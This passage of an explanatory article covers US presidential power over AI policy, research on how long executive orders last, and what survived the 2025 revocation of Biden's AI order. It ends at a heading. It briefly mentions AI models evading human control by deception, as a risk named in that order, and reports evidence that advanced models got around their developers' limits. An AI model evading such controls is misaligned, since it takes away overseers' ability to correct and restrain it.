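# Executive power over AI policy in the United States and how long that policy lasts

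## How presidents make AI policy and how it is undone

Executive power over artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States is the authority that presidents and federal agencies use to steer the development, sale and use of AI without a new act of Congress. Political scientists call such policymaking unilateral action. It accounts for most federal policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. President Joe Biden set out the first broad federal programme in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and has since signed his own orders on data centres, exports, federal purchasing and state law. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier models but have not passed a general law on them.

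Policy made without Congress can be undone as quickly as it was made, but the speed depends on its legal form. A president can cancel an executive order in an afternoon, while repealing a regulation may take an agency more than a year and require a written justification that holds up in court.

### Where the authority comes from

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have issued them since George Washington. Historians now count his request that department heads give an account of their affairs as one of the first, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide.

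An order has legal force only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to issue it. Article II of the Constitution vests the executive power in the president, makes the president commander in chief and requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Most domestic orders also depend at least partly on power that Congress has delegated by statute. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president may require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. Trump invoked the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Congress can also approve an order after the fact. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order on an Alaskan petroleum reserve, whether or not President Harding had the authority to draw the reserve's boundaries as he did.

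When someone challenges a president's claim to power, courts turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case from the Korean War. Hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but its lawyers admitted that Truman had not met the statutes' conditions. They argued instead that he had "inherent power" to avert a catastrophe. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, said that the power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman.

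Later judges have relied less on Black than on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had earlier served as attorney general. Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential action into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its maximum, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
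2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. Inaction by Congress may in practice invite the president to act, and the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president can win only if a court finds that the Constitution puts the subject beyond the reach of Congress.

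Jackson treated the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress, since Congress had set out other procedures, none of which Truman used. He admitted that his scheme for judging presidential power was somewhat over-simplified, and in 1981 the Supreme Court said that presidential actions fall along a spectrum from explicit authorisation by Congress to explicit prohibition. Courts still use Jackson's scheme to decide cases. In 2018 a federal appeals court used it to rule against a Trump order that cut off grants to "sanctuary" cities and counties. The judges reasoned that Congress controls spending and had never let the president put such a condition on grants.

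Congress has legislated little on frontier models, so a president who acts on them without a statute will often be in Jackson's twilight zone, where the law gives the least guidance. The safer course is to claim Congress's authority under an older statute broad enough to cover the case. Jackson did not think judges could settle this contest for Congress, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

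### The instruments

Executive orders are the best-known instrument. They usually instruct officials on how to run their agencies, and they affect private citizens by changing how those officials carry out the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains. They generally have no expiration date, so an order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a later president revokes it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

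Presidents also set defence and intelligence policy through national security memoranda, which are often secret. Biden issued the first one on AI in October 2024, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*. These memoranda also stay in force from one administration to the next unless a president rescinds or replaces them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not the president calls it an executive order.

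Agencies have instruments of their own, and some of them bind companies directly.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal officials and agencies; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over them | Days to months; effective on signing unless the president sets a later date | The same or a later president, by signing another order; Congress, by statute or by refusing funds; courts, if the president lacked authority |
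| National security memorandum | The National Security Council and senior security officials | Weeks to months; the text may stay secret | The same or a later president, by a new directive; Congress, by statute or by refusing funds |
| Rule (a binding agency regulation) | Everyone the underlying statute covers, including companies | Often more than a year; much faster under an exception | The agency, usually by repeating the whole process; Congress, by statute or a disapproval resolution; courts, by setting it aside |
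| Guidance | Nobody outside government, formally; it tells companies how an agency reads the law | Days to months | The agency, by withdrawing or replacing it, usually without a comment period |
| Licence letter | The company that receives it | Days | The agency, by withdrawing the letter or granting the licence; courts, in narrow circumstances |
| Contract term | The company that signs, and often its subcontractors | As fast as the parties can agree | Both parties, by amendment; the government, by ending the contract or dropping the term from later ones |
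| Voluntary agreement | Nobody, as a rule, though a company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deception | Days to weeks | Any signatory, by withdrawing |

The least familiar of these tools is the "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department, which administers controls on commercial exports, can use it to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The letter binds only that company and takes effect immediately, without public comment. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review, so the recipient has few ways to challenge it.

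An executive order can be nearly as quick. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office and the Justice Department review a draft before the president signs it, but a president who skips the review faces no penalty. An order is just as easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one small policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton cancelled the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

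Congress overrides executive orders much less often than presidents revoke them. A president can revoke an order alone, but Congress has to pass a bill, which a president who likes the order can veto. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order's implementation, or write the order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. Once the terms are in a statute, a president can end the policy only in the way the statute allows.

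### Making and repealing a rule

Rules take longer to make because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires a process known as notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and invites public comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. It must then consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final text with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House budget office reviews important rules at both the proposal and the final stage. Rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from notice and comment, and an agency can also skip the steps when it has "good cause", such as an emergency. It can then issue an interim rule first and take comments later.

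Repealing a rule counts as rulemaking, so a new administration must normally follow the same steps to remove a rule as the last one took to make it. It must also give adequate reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the country as children, because officials had not considered a narrower change or how much those people relied on the programme. That programme began as a departmental memorandum, so the duty to give reasons extends beyond formal rules.

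The Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot review a president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a president can revoke an order without explaining why. People can still sue the agency that carries out the change.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and allows Congress to cancel the rule by a joint resolution of disapproval. For about 60 days on which the Senate sits, senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate. The president must still sign it, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Once the resolution becomes law, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless a later statute allows it.

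Presidents rarely sign resolutions repealing their own administration's rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after the presidency changes party. Rules that agencies finish in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session can be reviewed again in the next one, so an incoming president's allies in Congress can try to overturn the outgoing president's late rules. Congress used the Act successfully once before 2017, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018, nearly always against policies from the Obama years.

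A change of party in Congress alone does much less. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities could pass a resolution against one of Trump's late-2026 AI rules, but a party-line vote would fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto.

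### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A week earlier he had complained to the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order is minor, but most of the limits on presidential power apply to it.

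Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text of the order. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, and must stop acknowledging the old term wherever the law permits. Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority and named no particular statute. He had little need for one, because choosing the words departments use in their own letters is ordinary management of the executive branch. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology soon posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

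The order did not change the legal definition of AI, and it gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning. That definition, which Congress wrote into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Only Congress can amend the statute. A president who told agencies to apply a different definition when carrying it out would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, where Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. Trump instead gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a new definition. If Congress enacted one, the effects could be large because, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out, agencies have built the current definition into contract requirements, reporting duties and grant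 programmes.

Trump also exempted existing regulations, contracts and grants. Rewording a regulation means amending it, which is subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. The government ordinarily cannot change a signed contract without the other party's agreement.

The president has even less power over private speech. The order places no duty on companies or individuals and carries no penalty. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regarded people who use the old term as "THE ENEMY", but he named no sanction. In late November he announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue staff guidance or question companies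 about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

Any later president could end the naming policy with one sentence in a new order, without a comment period or a stated reason. If Congress put "Super Intelligence" into the statute, removing the term would take another act of Congress.

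### Main federal AI actions, October 2023 to December 2026

The list excludes measures against individual AI developers. WashU Law catalogues the executive orders up to September 2025, and Lau and colleagues report the later decisions on chips. The plans of July 2025 and March 2026 appear in a White House statement, which 1news.az's *Белый дом* reports in Russian. Carter (2026) reports the October 2026 task force in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

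- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **28 March 2024:** The White House budget office issues guidance on agencies' own use of AI.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 on AI.
- **13 January 2025:** The Commerce Department announces a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, the learned numbers inside an AI model.
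- **14 January 2025:** Biden signs Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- **3 April 2025:** The White House budget office replaces the 2024 guidance on agencies' use of AI.
- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January export rule.
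- **3 June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump signs orders on data centres, "woke AI" in government and AI exports.
- **24 November 2025:** Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.
- **December 2025:** The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
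- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** The White House publishes recommendations for federal AI legislation.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" order and, with the leaders of six technology companies, a voluntary accord on frontier models.
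- **Early October 2026:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- **16 November 2026:** The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres.

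## How long executive policy lasts

The durability of a policy is how long it stays formally in force and keeps its practical effect. A policy can lose its formal force but keep its practical effect, or the reverse. In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered officials to close the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay within a year. When he left office, the order was still in force and the camp was still open. In 2015 he recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the Defense Department had passed on to local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but by then the department had turned most of the returned equipment into scrap, and the revocation made no practical difference to what police forces received. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) uses both cases to show how little a formal reversal can change.

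Revocation cancels a whole order. Amendment changes part of the text and keeps the rest in force. Presidents have repeatedly amended the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook of American military justice. Under non-enforcement, the text stays the same but officials stop applying it. From 2009, for example, the Obama Justice Department gave low priority to medical cannabis cases, although the drug remained illegal under federal law. An order can also become obsolete without anyone deciding to end it. For example, an order that closes federal offices for half a day has no effect after that day.

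The National Archives and the *Federal Register* keep tables of what became of each executive order. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that draws on those tables, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and "superseded" 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Presidents have used "supersede" for anything from a pay adjustment to a complete replacement. The tables do not show whether officials enforced an order or whether it still had a purpose, so statistical research on durability mostly measures revocation.

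### Which orders presidents revoke

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) is one of the few statistical studies of how long executive orders last. It examines the orders issued between 1937 and 2013. By the end of that period, the presidents who issued them or their successors had revoked about a quarter. Thrower used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. She tracked each order from the year a president signed it until the year a president revoked it, and counted orders still in force in 2013 as lasting at least until then.

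The particular version she used, a Cox proportional hazards model, estimates how much each feature of an order, or of the political climate, raises or lowers the hazard. The hazard is the chance that a president revokes the order in a given year if it has survived until then. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of study notes on the article, gives the main effect sizes:

| Feature of the order | Estimated difference in the hazard of revocation |
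|---|---|
| Issued under divided government, with Congress in the hands of the other party | 20% lower |
| Rests on a recently passed statute | 30% lower |
| Concerns foreign policy | 24% lower |

Presidents were more likely to revoke orders issued by ideological opponents and less likely to revoke any order in an election year.

These percentages are relative to a small base rate. *Between Two Fires* puts the average chance of revocation at 1.1% a year for orders issued between 1955 and 2013, so a 20% reduction would lower it to about 0.9%.

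Thrower attributes the effect of divided government to compromise. A president who faces a hostile Congress can expect a provocative order to lead to hearings, stalled nominees and budget cuts, and so writes a milder one. A later president has less to gain by revoking it. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower adds that conflict between the branches may improve the quality of an order. She cites preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that orders last longer when agencies have spent more time negotiating them.

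A hostile Congress discourages presidents from revoking executive orders as well as from issuing them. *Between Two Fires* finds that the odds of revocation are 86% lower when the other party controls Congress, and 56% lower in election years. Divided government has little effect on amendments, perhaps because smaller changes attract less retaliation. Orders on subjects the public cares about are more likely to be revoked or amended.

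### Dead orders and permanent outcomes

Lowande and Poznansky corrected Thrower's data and extended it to January 2021, for a total of roughly 6,500 orders. About 75% of them had never been revoked, which does not fit well with the usual account that each president wipes out the work of the last. Their explanation, which has little to do with parties, is that some orders produce outcomes a later president cannot reverse, or can reverse only at great expense, so revoking them achieves little.

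They call this property "outcome immutability". An order has it if it does at least one of the following:

- releases assets or people that the government cannot get back, for instance by selling land or declassifying documents;
- physically moves or alters property;
- designates assets or people for a specific purpose, such as a stretch of desert for bombing practice.

About 41% of the orders met the test. Presidents had revoked 21% of those orders and 30% of the rest. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at the presidential term after an order was issued and controlled for political conditions. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in that term, and immutable orders were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked than others.

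The measure is indirect because Lowande and Poznansky classified orders by what the text did, often from the title alone, and assumed officials had carried them out. An order that creates a task force counts as reversible even if the task force's advice later leads to the sale of a military base. Their case studies partly make up for this. For example, after Trump moved the American embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem in 2018, the government sold the ambassador's old residence near Tel Aviv, and Joe Biden said during his 2020 campaign that he would not move the embassy back.

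They also found that one executive order accounts for much of what looks like political reversal in the data. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original dataset. Most of those orders had long since served their purpose, and the White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". Reagan was campaigning against regulation and paperwork at the time, and newspapers covered the record number of revocations, but hardly any policy changed.

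This matters for Thrower's estimates because survival analysis normally treats each revocation as a separate event, and here one decision produced more than 360 of them. Thrower had checked for the problem, and her main effects weakened when she left out the Reagan order. Lowande and Poznansky found further errors, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors alone left the results broadly similar, but when they also changed the control variables, most of the effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The most consistent result was that presidents revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with. That finding deserves more confidence than the 20%, 30% and 24% in the table above, which are best read as rough indications.

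### Why the average says little about a prominent order

A prominent order that one party likes and the other dislikes is much less likely to last than a lifetime revocation rate of 25% might suggest.

Suppose that presidents have issued 1,000 orders, of which 950 are routine and 50 are prominent and partisan, and that 250 of them, or 25%, are later revoked. If those 250 include 40 of the partisan orders, then 80% of partisan orders are revoked, compared with about 22% of routine ones. Because most orders are routine, the overall rate barely reflects how often partisan orders are revoked.

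An order's risk of revocation also depends on timing. Thrower points out in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that presidents do much of their revoking in their first year. A partisan order faces most of its risk in the weeks after an opponent's inauguration. If the risk were a steady 1.1% a year, an order would take about 26 years to build up a 25% chance of revocation.

Incoming presidents vary widely in how many of their predecessors' orders they revoke. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*. The pace has since risen. By 9 February 2021, less than three weeks into his term, Biden had revoked 31 of Trump's 220 orders, or 14%, according to *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021). Lawfare's *Understanding Executive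 Orders 14148 and 14236* reports that Trump revoked 91 of Biden's orders in January and February 2025, 67 of them in a single order. Within six weeks of returning to office, Trump had therefore revoked more than half of the 162 orders Biden had signed.

Some older evidence, however, suggests that a change of party has a limited effect on whether orders are reversed. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) describes research by the political scientist James Pfiffner, who found that the average number of reversals per year did not differ much after a change of party. Lowande and Poznansky found a modest difference, with an opposing president raising the chance of revocation in the next term by about 4.5 percentage points. Both findings are averages over all kinds of orders, including many that neither party cares about, and rest largely on presidents who governed in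 less polarised times.

The pattern seems to have changed. In *Left, Right, Left* (2026), Laine studied 8,304 executive orders and presidential memoranda from 1945 to 2025 and found that since around 1995, presidents' reversals have focused increasingly on values and identity and less on practical problems. The strongest predictors of a future reversal were a policy's age, its visibility and whether presidents had reversed it before. Most orders directly disposed of government property or personnel until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has done so since Reagan. A modern order is therefore easier to undo than the typical order in a dataset that begins in 1937.

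A president can revoke an executive order even after it has been in force for decades. President Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246 of 1965, which barred federal contractors from discriminating, stayed in force under every president, including Trump in his first term, until Trump revoked it in 2025, according to Brookings' *An executive order explainer*.

### How an order can create its own defenders

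The 2009 cannabis policy moved no government property, and a later attorney general formally cancelled it, yet it survived in practice. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, explains how this can happen using a formal model centered on policy feedback, in which a policy gives some people money or influence that they can then use to defend it.

In the model a policy is a point on a line. The status quo is 0, and left-wing policies have negative numbers. There are two periods. In the first, a left-leaning president faces a right-leaning Congress. In the second, a right-leaning president takes over and Congress stays as it was, which makes survival as hard as possible for a left-wing policy. Two interest groups, L on the left and R on the right, try to influence the politicians. Events in each period follow the same order:

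1. Each group spends its budget on pulling Congress and the president towards its side. If L spends one unit more than R, the politicians act as if their own preferred policies lay one unit further left.
2. Congress decides whether to pass a law, which can move policy any distance, and the president decides whether to sign it.
3. If there is no law, the president may act alone, but can move policy only a distance *d* from the original status quo. This stands for the limits of the president's legal discretion.
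4. The resulting policy changes the groups' budgets for the next period.

In the simplest version of the last step, L's new budget is its starting budget minus β*x*, and R's is its starting budget plus β*x*. Here *x* is the policy from the first period and β (beta) is the strength of feedback. A left-wing policy has a negative *x*, so it raises L's budget and lowers R's, and a larger β makes both changes larger.

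Foster illustrates the model with a Congress that prefers a policy of 1, a discretion limit of 0.5 and a starting budget of 2 for R. Suppose L also starts with 2. The groups cancel each other out, Congress passes nothing and the president moves policy alone to −0.5. To get a law instead, L would have needed a starting budget above 3.5, enough to pull Congress past the point that the president could reach alone. Then the new president arrives, who prefers 1, as Congress does. What happens next depends on feedback:

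| Strength of feedback (β) | L's new budget | R's new budget | Policy under the new president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1, exactly what the new government wants |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0, the original status quo |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1, further left than the order went |

Foster says that a policy persists only if it ends up further in L's direction than the first president left it, which in this example requires β above 1.5. This standard is demanding because with β at 1.2, the new government would move policy to −0.2, and Foster would count the order as reversed even though L would keep part of its gain.

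The model also suggests that laws may outlast orders partly because the groups that win them are stronger, and not only because laws are harder to repeal. A group that can get a law through an unfriendly Congress is already strong, and it will still be strong when the law needs defending. Groups that have to settle for an order are usually weak, and they will lose to the next hostile president unless the order itself makes them stronger.

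Foster applies the model to cannabis. In 2012 voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational use. The Justice Department issued a memorandum that mostly left the matter to the states, though many people had expected the Obama administration to sue or send in federal agents. A legal industry developed, bringing jobs, tax revenue and lobbyists, and by 2016 Microsoft was offering state governments software to track cannabis sales. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded this guidance. Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by holding up 20 Justice Department nominations over three months, until he received a promise that the department would leave Colorado's industry alone. Two years after the rescission, federal prosecutors had not visibly resumed enforcement.

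Other orders never gain such defenders. Reagan's "Mexico City policy" denied American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since then, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have restored it, because neither action has shifted the balance of power enough to deter the next president. Feedback can also be negative, if a policy provokes its opponents into organising. A president with little legal discretion may be unable to do enough to create a constituency. If the discretion limit in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the feedback needed for persistence rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

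The model leaves out how long the feedback takes, which may matter more than anything above. It has two periods, and the feedback is complete by the start of the second. In practice, a successor can revoke an order before anyone has built a business on it. The cannabis industry had about five years between the state votes and Sessions's decision. The cannabis case shows only that the mechanism can work, since Foster chose it as an illustration and did not measure how often orders create defenders of this kind.

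Foster's argument suggests another explanation for Thrower's result on divided government. Presidents who expect no help from Congress may choose subjects on which an order will build support over time. Their orders would then last longer even if no more moderate than others.

### What this implies for AI orders

According to the research, a prominent AI order that the parties disagree about is likely to be short-lived. Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, even though he signed it while Republicans controlled the House, a condition Thrower associates with longer-lasting orders. A modestly lower average yearly risk of revocation offers little protection when an opponent has promised to revoke the order.

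How easily an order can be reversed depends largely on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky's data include 104 orders on technology, and fewer than 10% of them had immutable outcomes, compared with 73% of orders on transport and 42% of those on public lands. An AI order that asks agencies for plans, reports or new guidance is reversible, like most of these technology orders. Decisions that put physical things beyond the government's reach are harder to reverse. A president can stop further sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but cannot recall chips already delivered. A data centre on leased federal land would be nearly as hard to undo.

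Foster's model also suggests that, other things being equal, orders that loosen control over AI should be harder to reverse than orders that tighten it. Permission to export chips or build data centres brings large gains to a few companies, which have the money and the motive to defend it. A duty to test or report on models spreads its benefits thinly across the public, while its costs fall on some of the country's richest companies. The prediction could fail if there is a public backlash against data centres, because feedback would then work against the policy.

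Presidents may also keep an opponent's AI order if it adds to their power. "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it," Thrower said in *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects*. A Democratic successor might well revoke Trump's statements of AI policy but keep whatever gives the White House early access to new models.

Applying these findings to AI requires some extrapolation. The main datasets end in 2013 or January 2021, before any of the orders on frontier models, and 104 technology orders over more than eight decades are a weak basis for predictions about one technology. The datasets also cover only executive orders. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which examines directives from 1946 to 2020, finds that presidents turn to memoranda and other less visible instruments when the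 other party controls Congress. Trump will be in that position from January 2027. The datasets also exclude the licence letters, contract terms and voluntary agreements through which the government now deals with individual AI companies.

AI orders may be more likely than most executive orders to become obsolete. An order requiring tests designed for the models of 2025 could remain in force for decades, and be counted as surviving in a study like Thrower's, long after developers had stopped building anything the tests applied to.

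## What survived the revocation of Biden's AI order

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, agencies had spent almost 15 months carrying it out. They had issued guidance, proposed rules and announced a new institute. Much of that work was legally separate from the order, so revoking the order did not cancel it.

### What the order required

Biden's order filled 36 pages of the *Federal Register*. It set out eight principles on subjects including safety, competition, civil rights, and the government's own use of AI. It also gave agencies a long list of tasks, many of which were to study a problem or write guidance.

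The main demand on AI companies concerned "dual-use foundation models". Biden used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make biological weapons, exploiting software flaws or evading human control by deception. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Citing the Defense Production Act, Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report on:

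- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

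Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers' identities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the department, had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming. Other sections of the order led to the budget office's guidance on agencies' use of AI and to the national security memorandum of October 2024.

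### The arguments over revocation

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which listed it 59th, at section 2(ggg), according to Counsel Stack. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it stifled innovation, MeriTalk reported at the time. Trump called it excessively regulatory and said it held back American technology in a global race with China and others, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

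Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to write an action plan, review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). Officials were free to keep what they found useful. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) overstates the order by describing it as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures on advanced models.

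Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that the agencies' work had followed bipartisan interest in Congress. She added that it largely matched Trump's first-term priorities for AI.

The claim that the order stifled innovation is hard to support from its direct effects, because Commerce never finished either of the rules that would have placed lasting duties on AI companies. The claim is easier to defend as a prediction, because Biden had told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. Companies therefore had some reason to expect that voluntary guidance would become regulation.

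### Two unfinished rules

The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Trump ordered a regulatory freeze on 20 January 2025, which stopped agencies from proposing or completing rules until his appointees had reviewed them. Because a proposed rule binds nobody, the new administration could leave it unfinished rather than repeal it through notice and comment. The explainer judged the rule unlikely to survive in its existing form, partly because some Republicans in Congress considered it a misuse of the Defense Production Act.

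An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may submit them for review. Klare attributes the administration's change of approach partly to evidence that advanced models had got around the limits their developers set. Another cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved highly proficient at finding flaws in software. The reviews give officials an early look at new models, which was part of the purpose of Biden's rule, but they do not require companies to report on training in progress, the security of model weights or the size of computing clusters.

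The customer-identification rule for cloud providers also stalled. Commerce proposed it in January 2024 and had not finished it when the freeze began. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the proposal's central concern, that foreign adversaries could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply large amounts of computing power to firms based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

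Commerce expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the centre starts using them for restricted customers.

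The two rules would cover different transactions. Biden's would have applied to American cloud companies and their foreign customers in general, and would have required reports to the government on individual training runs. Trump's is tied to the chips and applies to customers from a limited set of countries. It also rests on export-control law, whereas Biden's relied on emergency economic powers.

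### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST under authority it already held, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, so the institute survived the revocation of Biden's order. Commerce had announced the institute a day or so after Biden signed the order, and many people thought the order had created it.

By then the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and Biden's national security memorandum had made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked Congress to establish it in law, and members of both parties had sponsored bills to do so.

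Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in January 2025 that the new administration would at least rename the AI Safety Institute, with more emphasis on innovation and American leadership. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He nevertheless kept the institute's main function, voluntary testing of models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also added tasks that suited the administration, including assessing Chinese and other foreign systems and opposing foreign regulation of American companies.

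This looks like the policy feedback Foster described, since the companies the institute worked with had reasons to defend it. But the administration also wanted to know what advanced models could do, and might have kept the testers without any lobbying.

### Guidance on the use of AI

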